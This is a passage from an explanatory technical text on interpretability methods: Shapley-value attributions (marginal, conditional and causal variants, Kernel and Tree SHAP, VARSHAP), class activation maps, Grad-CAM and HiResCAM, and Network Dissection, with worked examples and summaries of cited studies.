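*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditional values, repeats an argument in their favour, that they measure how much a model depends on the information a feature carries, whether or not the feature appears in its formula. Suppose a lender removes gender from its model but keeps other features that reveal it. Gender then gets no credit under marginal values but some under conditional values, which could alert an auditor to the indirect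 dependence. Sundararajan and Najmi count it as a fault that conditional values can credit a feature the model doesn't use.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested one example of each kind. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant change up to ten features to the average value, starting with those the attributions ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when applicants followed the marginal ranking. This result was nearly inevitable because the model was linear on the log-odds scale they used to measure risk, and on that scale a feature's marginal value is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average.

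In their second example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes. The aim here was to learn about biology, so it helped to credit genes that the model had dropped. They also point out that fitting the model with elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, can spread the credit without conditioning.

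Their study of mortality in US health survey data also shows that conditional attributions for an unchanged model depend on which unused features the analyst lists. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. When body mass index was included among the features to explain, the conditional method gave it credit and reduced the relative importance of the others.

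In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as unsettled and treats them as measuring different quantities, even though his own method is conditional. He notes that recent releases of the SHAP software for tree models use marginal values by default. Marginal values seem the better default for understanding what a model computes, because a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. Their weakness is still the impossible inputs, which matter most when features are strongly correlated.

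*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a further version that uses knowledge of what causes what in the world. When two features are correlated only because they share a cause, this method gives the same values as the marginal version. When they influence each other, it gives the same values as the symmetric conditional version. Its drawback, as Chen, Covert and colleagues observe, is that the causal relationships are unknown in the vast majority of applications.

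The other version draws every missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the AND model and two features that are always equal. The average output is 0.5 on the real data but 0.25 if each feature is drawn separately, so when both features are 1, the total to divide is either 0.5 or 0.75. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts rated this version the clearest, although it produces more impossible inputs than the ordinary marginal version.

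### Computing the values

An exact calculation requires v for every group of features, and M features form 2^M groups. Twenty features form about a million groups, and thirty about a billion. Calculating marginal values requires running the model once per background input for each group. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives 2^M as the minimum number of operations for the direct calculation.

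One shortcut is to sample orderings of the features. The algorithm draws a random ordering, starts from a background input, and changes the features one by one to their values in the input being explained. It credits each feature with the resulting change in output. For a fixed background input, one ordering of M features takes M + 1 runs of the model, and the contributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. Averaging over more orderings brings the estimates closer to the exact values.

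*Kernel SHAP* uses regression instead. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression returns Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and gives each altered copy the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features present in the copy, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many features from M. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent. This forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in both cases, which guarantees local accuracy.

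For the toy models at input 11 with baseline 00, these constraints set the constant term to 0 and make the two coefficients add up to 1. The only other copies are 10 and 01, and each has a weight of 1/(2 × 1 × 1) = 0.5. For AND, both copies output 0, so the regression minimises 0.5φ₁² + 0.5φ₂². For OR, both output 1, so it minimises 0.5(1 − φ₁)² + 0.5(1 − φ₂)². Since φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, the solution in both cases is φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.5, which matches the calculation from orderings.

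LIME gives an altered copy of the input less weight the more features it is missing. Kernel SHAP gives high weights to copies with very few features present and to copies with nearly all of them present. With 15 features, a copy with either one or 14 present has a weight of 0.067, while a copy with seven has a weight of 0.00004. The copies with the most weight may therefore look nothing like the original input.

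When there are many features, Kernel SHAP samples some of the groups and solves an approximate regression. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared several sampling methods on tree models. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each group with its complement improved fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, the best methods took more samples for the features whose contributions varied most.

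*PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features to the regression, then converts the result back into ordinary Shapley values. In its experiments, adding any number of interactions made the estimates more accurate. However, the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms, as *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes. With 100 features, including every pair raises the number of terms from 100 to 5,050, so the regression takes about 2,550 times as long for the same number of samples.

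### Faster methods for trees and neural networks

For a linear model, marginal Shapley values need no sampling, because each is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. *Interventional Tree SHAP* also calculates exact values for decision trees, by comparing the input with one background input at a time. At each split, the feature makes a difference only if the two inputs take different branches. A mixture of the two inputs can therefore reach a given leaf only if certain features come from the original and certain others from the background. The algorithm uses a direct formula to calculate the Shapley values for each leaf, then adds them up over all the leaves. Its running time is proportional to the size of the model and the number of background inputs.

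*Path-dependent Tree SHAP* does not need background inputs. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. This weighted average is meant to approximate the conditional average, but it can be far off. In the example of two equal features, suppose the model is a tree that splits only on x₁. If only x₂ is known, the algorithm gives each branch a weight of one half, and the output is 0.5. As a result, x₂ gets a SHAP value of 0, but its true conditional value is 0.25.

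For neural networks, *Deep SHAP* builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT. It compares the activations for the input with those for a background input, and passes the difference in output back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons at each step. This takes about as much computation as running the network once for each background input. But dividing credit layer by layer does not generally give the Shapley values of the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product x₁x₂x₃, when every feature is 1 and the baseline is 0. If the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, the features get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes x₂x₃ first, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The true Shapley values are 1/3 each in both cases, because the function is the same.

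| Method | Models | Treatment of missing features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling orderings | Any | Usually marginal | Improves with more samples |
| Kernel SHAP | Any | Marginal in the original version | Improves with more samples |
| Linear SHAP | Linear | Marginal | Exact |
| Interventional Tree SHAP | Trees | Marginal | Exact for the chosen background inputs |
| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | Trees | Branch weights approximate the conditional version | Biased |
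| Deep SHAP | Neural networks | Marginal | Biased |

When used to approximate Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition, all the marginal methods in the table assume that the known features are independent of the missing ones. Deep SHAP also replaces non-linear parts of the network with linear approximations. If the goal is to find the marginal values themselves, the independence assumption is unnecessary, and Kernel SHAP and Interventional Tree SHAP estimate those values even when the features are correlated.

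### Large language models

The number of groups is a much bigger problem for language models. A 200-word prompt has about 10^60 possible groups of words, and each run of the model takes a lot of computation. Treating whole phrases or sentences as features reduces the number of groups but makes the attributions coarser.

Language models' output is also often partly random, so two runs on the same words can give different payoffs. A phrase that has no effect on the model could then appear to contribute something. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) find in *llmSHAP* that which Shapley guarantees still hold under this randomness depends on the implementation. They also describe a trade-off between speed and agreement with the exact Shapley values.

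*TokenShapley* (2025) attributes individual tokens of a language model's response to the context it was given. To avoid sampling, it uses a nearest-neighbour model for the attribution, because exact Shapley values take far less computation for such models. The values are exact only for the nearest-neighbour model, so they describe the language model only as far as the two models agree. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies baseline Shapley values to language models that classify financial text. It reports that the values satisfy several conditions drawn from financial knowledge, but names the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

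### How distant data affects a local explanation

SHAP's explanation of a single prediction depends on the background data, most of which may be very different from the input. Suppose again that a lender's score is 0.7 times income plus 0.3 times savings. An applicant has an income of 5 and the average income in the background data is 4, so income gets 0.7 × (5 − 4) = 0.7. If the lender adds wealthy customers to the background data and the average rises to 6, income gets 0.7 × (5 − 6) = −0.7, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed. Both attributions are correct, because each measures how much income contributes to the difference between this applicant's score and the average score, and the average has changed. But a user would be wrong to conclude from the negative attribution that raising the applicant's income would lower the score.

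Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, call this problem global dependence. They simulated three groups of patients, with two measurements, X₁ and X₂, for each patient. In the first dataset, the outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂ for everyone. In the second, they changed the formula for one group to X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. They trained networks on the two datasets and explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of a different group, whose formula had not changed. SHAP's attribution for X₂ was positive in the first dataset and negative in the second. The sign also changed when they replaced the networks with the exact formulas, so errors in training were not the cause. LIME's attributions were much more consistent.

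Their remedy, VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes the payoff. It adds random noise to the missing features, centred on their values in the input, and measures how much the model's output varies:

v(S) = variance of the output when the features in S are fixed and the others have noise

A feature is important if fixing its value greatly reduces this variance. The noise for each feature is proportional to that feature's spread in the training data, and a scaling factor sets how far from the input the method samples. Distant inputs affect the result only through that spread.

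VARSHAP's attributions, however, do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For a linear model with independent noise, a feature's attribution is −w² times the variance of its noise, where w is its weight. If the noise has a variance of 1, the lender's income and savings get −0.49 and −0.09, and income would get −0.49 whether its weight were 0.7 or −0.7. The attributions also add up to a change in variance rather than to the prediction. Users must choose a scaling factor, much as they must choose a kernel width for LIME, although the settings that Gajewski and colleagues tested performed similarly.

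VARSHAP can also create impossible inputs, because it adds noise to each feature independently. Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge that this may work poorly for correlated features, and suggest conditional noise as future work.

One study compared eight configurations of VARSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME on digit images and two tabular datasets. VARSHAP had the best average rank, 3.39, compared with 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with background data and at least 5.51 for LIME. It led mainly because it scored well on stability and simplicity. Kernel SHAP with background data ranked first on the standard versions of all three faithfulness measures, which test whether highly ranked features really affect the output. LIME did best on the variants of these measures labelled "black", so the faithfulness ranking depended on how the test removed a feature.

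## How class activation maps show where a network looks

LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate how much a region of an image matters by altering the image and rerunning the model, often thousands of times. CAM needs only one run because it applies to networks whose class score is a sum of contributions from different positions in the image. It draws those contributions as a *heatmap*, a picture that colours each region by its importance.

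### From the class score to the map

Zhou and colleagues derive the map by changing the order of a sum. Let f_k(x, y) be the activation of unit k in the last convolutional layer at position (x, y). The network first adds up each unit's activation map, a step known as *global pooling*:

F_k = Σ f_k(x, y), summed over all positions

A linear layer then multiplies each total by a weight w_kc, which depends on the unit k and the class c. The sum of the results is the class's raw score before softmax:

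S_c = Σ w_kc F_k, summed over all units

The order of addition makes no difference, so we can instead add up the weighted units at each position first:

M_c(x, y) = Σ w_kc f_k(x, y), summed over all units

S_c = Σ M_c(x, y), summed over all positions

M_c is the class activation map. Its cells add up exactly to the class score because Zhou and colleagues set the bias, a constant that the linear layer would otherwise add, to zero. Many networks average each activation map instead of summing it, which divides the score by the number of positions but leaves the pattern unchanged. The last step is to enlarge the map to the size of the image. For a map of 14 by 14 cells and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

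### A worked heatmap

Suppose a network has two units, each with an activation map of 2 by 2 positions. Its weights for "ski resort" are 0.5 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, and its weights for "glacier" are 1 and −1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Activation of unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Map for "ski resort" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
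| Map for "glacier" | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| "Ski resort" minus "glacier" | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The map for "ski resort" has two equally hot cells that come from different units. Unit 1 might respond to snow and unit 2 to chairlifts. The map shows where the evidence is, but not what each unit responds to. It also doesn't show that unit 1 has a strong activation and a small weight, while unit 2 has the reverse.

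The map for "glacier" has a negative cell because unit 2 lowers the score for that class. Software often sets negative cells to zero and rescales the rest so that the highest cell is 1. The heatmap would then show only the top left cell, and its cells would no longer add up to the score.

A hot cell can lower the probability of the class it appears to support. The top left cell adds 2 to the score for "ski resort" but 4 to the score for "glacier". If these are the only two classes, softmax turns the total scores of 4 and 2 into a probability of 0.88 for "ski resort". Without unit 1's activation, the scores would be 2 and −2, and the probability would rise to 0.98.

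The last row of the table shows this. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, describes a variant called Finer-CAM that maps this kind of difference between two classes. Finer-CAM located objects better than ordinary maps did on photographs of birds and cars, where many classes look alike. The user has to choose the class to compare against, and the method works best when the two classes look similar.

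### The cost of the architecture

The derivation works only if just pooling and one linear layer come between the last activation maps and the score. VGG-16's three fully connected layers break this condition, because the non-linear steps between them make the effect of one position on the score depend on the activations at the others. Zhou and colleagues replaced such layers in three networks with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 units, followed by pooling and a single linear layer, and trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

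They report that this lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. That figure fits the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right class is not among the network's five best guesses, which rose by 0.8 points for VGG and 1.9 for GoogLeNet. The error of the single best guess rose more, by 2.2 and 3.1 points. For AlexNet, an older network, the single-best-guess error rose by 8.5 points, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced the increase to 2.3. A less obvious drawback is that the heatmaps explain the altered network, not the original one.

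Other networks don't have to be changed, because they already end in pooling and one linear layer. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNet and DenseNet among them.

### Finding objects without box labels

Zhou and colleagues tested the maps on a 2014 ImageNet benchmark in which a system must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Their networks had learned only from class labels, without any boxes. To produce a box, the researchers kept the cells with values above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

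Their best network, based on GoogLeNet, had a top-5 localization error of 42.9%. The error fell to 37.1% when they spread the five guesses over tight and loose boxes for the three most likely classes. This was close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with box labels, a surprising result in 2015. The comparison makes CAM look somewhat better than it was, because a GoogLeNet trained with box labels reached 26.7%.

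Average pooling also gave a lower error than keeping only each unit's highest activation, 43.0% compared with 45.3% on the benchmark's validation photographs. Zhou and colleagues explain that averaging encourages a network to respond to every distinctive part of an object, while taking the maximum encourages it to find just one.

These results show that a network can learn roughly where objects are from class labels alone. They are weaker evidence that the heatmaps explain predictions. As Draelos and Carin point out, a network might recognise trains by the tracks, or boats by the water. A correct explanation would highlight the tracks and score badly on a test that rewards outlining the train. A method that always outlined the most prominent object would score well on the same test, even if the network had ignored that object.

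Draelos and Carin therefore reject intersection over union (IoU) as a measure of whether an explanation is correct. IoU is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. Draelos and Carin accept it as a way to study a network once the explanation method is known to be faithful. In their experiments, faithful maps had an average IoU of about 29% with the objects, which they took as a sign that the networks were partly using backgrounds and related objects. But a low IoU can also mean that a network relies on a small part of the object. For example, the maps that Zhou and colleagues show for "hen" highlight the bird's head.

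### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special architecture by replacing the linear layer's weights with gradients, the rates at which the class score changes with each activation. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z positions of a unit's activation map to get one weight for the unit:

α_kc = (1/Z) Σ ∂S_c/∂f_k(x, y), summed over all positions

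It then adds up the weighted activation maps and sets negative cells to zero:

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σ α_kc f_k(x, y)), summed over all units

In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same at every position and proportional to w_kc, so Grad-CAM gives the same pattern as CAM, except that it sets negative cells to zero. In other networks, weighting the maps by α_kc amounts to treating everything after the chosen layer as linear.

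Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a network for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the lower part of the hydrant for "red" and its cap for "yellow". The network needs no retraining, so VGG-16 keeps its original accuracy. Grad-CAM and CAM performed about equally well on the ImageNet box test. With one guess, Grad-CAM's error was 56.5% and CAM's was 57.2%, but with five guesses CAM was slightly better, at 45.1% against 46.4%.

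Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the effect of covering patches of the image, a more direct test of what the network used. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods, although a correlation of 0.254 is still weak.

Selvaraju and colleagues' most practical example is a VGG-16 network that they trained to tell doctors from nurses. It did well on held-out pictures from the same image search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. Heatmaps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles, and it was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures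 the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The heatmaps showed only which parts of a picture the network used, so the researchers also needed to examine its errors and the make-up of the training data to conclude that it had learned a gender stereotype.

### When averaging gradients misleads

Grad-CAM gives each unit a single weight for the whole image, but some networks weight the same unit differently at different positions. Suppose a network has one unit with activations of 4 at the top left, 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The network's final layer weights the unit by 1 at the top left, −0.5 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The top left adds 4 to the score and the bottom right subtracts 2, so the score is 2.

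Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 0.125 and multiplies both activations by it. Both cells get 0.5, so the heatmap highlights the region that lowered the score just as much as it highlights the region that raised it. If the weight at the bottom right were −1.5, the average would be negative and the whole heatmap would be blank, even though the top left would still add 4 to the score.

Draelos and Carin identified this problem and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the units:

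HiResCAM map = Σ f_k(x, y) × ∂S_c/∂f_k(x, y), summed over all units

In the example, HiResCAM gives 4 and −2, the true contributions. The HiResCAM paper proves that this always holds for the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The gradients there are the fully connected layer's weights, so multiplying them by the activations gives the terms that the network adds up to get the score. The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For networks that end in pooling and one linear layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same explanation, so averaging the gradients does no harm.

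To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling step. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 object classes. HiResCAM's error was zero, but the proof guarantees this, so the result adds no independent evidence. Crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted regions to be larger for most classes, and usually more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also had a higher average IoU with the objects than HiResCAM, at 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet version and 29.4% against 28.9% for the DenseNet version. The less faithful method was slightly better at outlining objects, which supports Draelos and Carin's argument against judging explanations by IoU.

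Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmap might reject a network that was basing its prediction on the right organ.

Researchers have proposed many other ways to weight the units. Eshghi and colleagues describe Score-CAM, which uses each unit's activation map as a mask on the image and takes the network's score for the masked image as the unit's weight. Score-CAM doesn't need gradients, but it can require a separate run for every unit, or 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. LIFT-CAM treats the activation maps as features and approximates their SHAP values. Eshghi and colleagues find that no weighting rule is fast, detailed, faithful and applicable to every model all at once. Papers also measure these qualities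 in different ways, so their results often can't be compared.

### Heatmaps for vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a *token*, a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called *attention* mixes information between tokens. Some vision transformers average the final tokens and apply one linear layer to the result. CAM's derivation also applies to these networks, with tokens in place of positions and token entries in place of units.

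But the mixing makes the map harder to interpret. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) applied the final linear layer separately to each cell of the last grid, which amounts to computing the maps for all classes at once. In two networks that use attention, Swin and MaxViT, at least one cell outside the object's box had the object's class as its top prediction in about 90% of photographs. When he hid the object, the rates fell to 36% and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object. The effect was smaller in three convolutional networks, where the rates were 35% to 55% before he hid the object and 25% to 35% afterwards. CAM correctly divides the score among the cells of the final grid, but the evidence in a high-scoring cell may have come from pixels elsewhere in the image.

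Karjauv's maps also show that pooling can hide a correct prediction made in an individual cell. On a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, MaxViT predicted the right class for only 23.3%, but that class was the top prediction in at least one cell for 56.9%. This test is lenient, since one cell is enough to pass, but it suggests that some errors occur because averaging dilutes the evidence for a small object.

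The standard vision transformer adds an extra *class token*, and its classifier uses only that token rather than an average over all of them, so CAM no longer applies. Grad-CAM requires several choices that it doesn't require for a convolutional network. The user must choose a layer, one of several sets of values within it, and whether the weights come from the class token's gradients or from an average over the patches. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports well over 100 plausible combinations for one common model. Among its maps for a single photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Certain maps from the final layer were nearly blank because the patch tokens there no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero.

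Few researchers report these choices fully. Wall and colleagues searched certain publishers in April 2026 and examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these papers, 58% cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 15% justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on a paper that did. Without these details, readers can't reproduce a heatmap or tell whether the researchers picked the most convincing one.

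*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes its method more clearly than most papers. It uses a normalisation layer at the end of the network and rearranges the tokens into a grid, which it describes as common practice. Its main finding is that larger models do not consistently have better-localised explanations. Draelos and Carin's objection applies to this finding, since a heatmap can be faithful without matching the object.

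*Interpretable Classification of Levantine Ceramic Thin Sections via Neural Networks* (2025) uses a version of Grad-CAM for a ResNet and attention maps for a transformer. Attention maps show how strongly each token draws on the others. Eshghi and colleagues caution that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the final class. They describe alternatives that trace relevance back from the output through every layer, but these need detailed access to the model's internals.

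In Wall and colleagues' audit, 77% of the papers used the heatmaps only as illustrations. Another 13% built them into a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask or to give a segmentation program a first guess at an object's outline. A poorly specified heatmap can change the results there, as well as the explanation. Nearly a third of the papers studied models that combine images and text. In these models, a heatmap for the word "dog" may show which patches support a match between the picture and a caption, rather than why a classifier chose the class "dog".

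## How Network Dissection labels the units of a network

The names "snow" and "chairlifts" for the two units in the "ski resort" heatmap example were guesses, because a class activation map does not show what a unit responds to. Network Dissection replaces such guesses with a measurement. It runs a network on thousands of images already labelled for objects, textures, colours and so on, then names each unit after the concept that best matches the places where the unit is most active.

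*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extends the original study to more networks and adds experiments.

### The labelled images

The method needs images labeled with many kinds of concept. No single dataset had enough, so Bau and colleagues merged five existing ones into Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). It has roughly 60,000 images and covers 1,197 concepts in six categories.

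| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | Area each label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Individual pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Individual pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Individual pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Individual pixels |

The rows add up to 1,376 rather than 1,197, probably because some words count in more than one category. Software assigned the colour labels, using eleven common colour names.

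The source datasets had different labels for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". They also excluded 29 overly general words, such as "machine" for a car, and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel from the left front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

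### From activations to a label

The network processes every image in Broden once, and the software records each unit's activation map. This requires no retraining and no gradients.

The next step is to decide when a unit counts as active. Because some units have much larger activations than others, Network Dissection gives each unit k its own threshold T_k, chosen so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all positions in all images. A unit with a 14-by-14 map produces about 11.8 million activations over 60,000 images, and roughly 59,000 of them exceed the threshold. That is an average of about one position per image, but a selective unit might exceed its threshold at 20 positions in one photograph and at none in the next 19.

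The activation map is much coarser than the labels, so the software enlarges it to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation. The pixels at which the enlarged map reaches T_k form the unit's mask, M_k(x), for image x. The pixels that have the label c form a second region, L_c(x). The score for the pair is their IoU over the dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|, with both sums over images x

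The top sum counts the pixels in both regions, and the bottom sum counts those in at least one. For each concept, the sums include only images that have some label from that concept's category. Many texture images, for instance, have no object labels. If the unit were active on a dog in one of them, counting that image would lower the unit's score for "dog" only because nobody had labeled the dog.

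Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The two regions together cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Even if the whole mask were on dogs, the IoU would be only 1,000/3,000, or about 0.33, because the mask is smaller than the labelled region.

The software calculates this score for every concept and labels the unit with the highest-scoring one. If that score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a *detector* for the concept. To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, which are the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. Ten dog detectors in the same layer add one to the count.

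### Changes in the 2020 version

Broden limits the method to images that people have labelled. In their 2020 study of a VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau and colleagues instead used a segmentation model, a separate network trained to outline objects, parts and materials in any photograph. They report 1,825 concepts, although the counts in their methods section add up to 1,823 (335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours). Most of the parts are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object. Bau and colleagues also raised the share of positions that count as active from 0.5% to 1%.

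With this version, the last convolutional layer had units that matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, although the network's training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane". Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training. A cut-off on the unit's highest activation separated the two classes of aeroplane from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the accuracies on aeroplanes and on everything else.

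The segmentation model makes mistakes too. Its average IoU with human labels was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit could therefore respond to exactly the right pixels and still get a low score because the segmentation model had outlined the object badly.

### A low bar for a match

An IoU of 0.04 is a weak match. If a mask and a labelled region each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels gives an IoU of 77/(2,000 − 77) ≈ 0.04004. The unit then counts as a detector even though its mask covers less than 8% of the labelled region and more than 92% of the mask lies outside it.

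However, a score of 0.04 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A mask covering a random 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of less than 0.005 with any concept, however common, so a detector's score is at least eight times the score expected by chance. A passing score is good evidence that the unit has some association with the concept, but not that it reliably detects the concept.

The size of a concept also affects which labels are possible. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 with a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, even if the whole mask is inside the concept. Loosening the activation threshold enlarges the mask, which makes large concepts easier to match. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found with one unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses. With a loose threshold, the best match for both was the colour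 brown. They chose a tight threshold to bring out more specific concepts, so each label describes only a unit's strongest activations.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether such units should be called detectors. They took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks, two GoogLeNets and a VGG-16, and measured its responses to ImageNet photographs. Buses activated the units more on average than other things did, but the two sets of responses overlapped a lot. None of the three units met an older criterion for object detectors, which requires at least 75% of the 60 images that most activate a unit to show the same object.

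This result is compatible with the airplane unit's 85.6% accuracy because the rarity of an object affects the two measures differently. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. Suppose the unit is right 85.6% of the time both on aeroplanes and on everything else. In 100,000 photographs spread evenly over the classes, it would pick out 171 of the 200 aeroplanes, but also about 14,400 of the 99,800 other photographs. Roughly 99% of the photographs it picked out would not be aeroplanes.

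Gale and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet. Of the units they tested, the best at separating one class from other images was a unit for Monarch butterflies. Even at its best cut-off, more than 99% of the images that passed were not Monarchs. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more butterflies. Of the 60 images that most activated another butterfly unit, 59 were Monarchs, but those were only 5% of the Monarchs in the dataset. Gale and colleagues accept that such units respond to features more common in one class than in others, but they object to the word "detector" because it suggests something much more selective.

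Bau and colleagues defend the 0.04 threshold on the grounds that their main comparisons do not depend on it. A different threshold changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but the order of the networks stays the same. This is a good reason to trust the comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show whether the label on a particular unit is accurate.

### How people rated the labels

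Bau and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. The phrase came either from the software or from people who had described the unit in an earlier study, and raters did not know which. A unit counted as interpretable if raters agreed that the human-written phrase fitted.

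| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Raters accepted human-written phrase | Raters accepted Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The software's labels did best in the last layer, where raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of the human-written phrases. These percentages leave out the 62 units in that layer that people could not describe. If we count those units as failures, the software's acceptance rate falls to about 54%.

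The results in the last layer also varied by category. Raters accepted 75% of the software's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels, while they accepted 96% of the human-written phrases for the texture units. For scenes, they accepted slightly more of the software's labels (86%) than of the human-written phrases (81%). Some disagreements were about how to describe a pattern. In the fourth layer, for example, the software labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

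The raters saw only the regions that activated each unit most, so their votes do not show whether a label fits the unit's weaker activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives a reason to expect that labels often won't fit them. Participants saw some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. When the new images were the most extreme in the dataset, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In two networks, accuracy fell sharply when the new images were slightly less extreme, drawn from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations.

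### What the early comparisons found

Counting unique detectors let researchers compare networks in a way that classification accuracy did not. In every network that Zhou and colleagues dissected layer by layer, the later layers had more object and scene detectors. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, while the last layer had many more object and part detectors. This makes sense because later layers build on the outputs of earlier ones.

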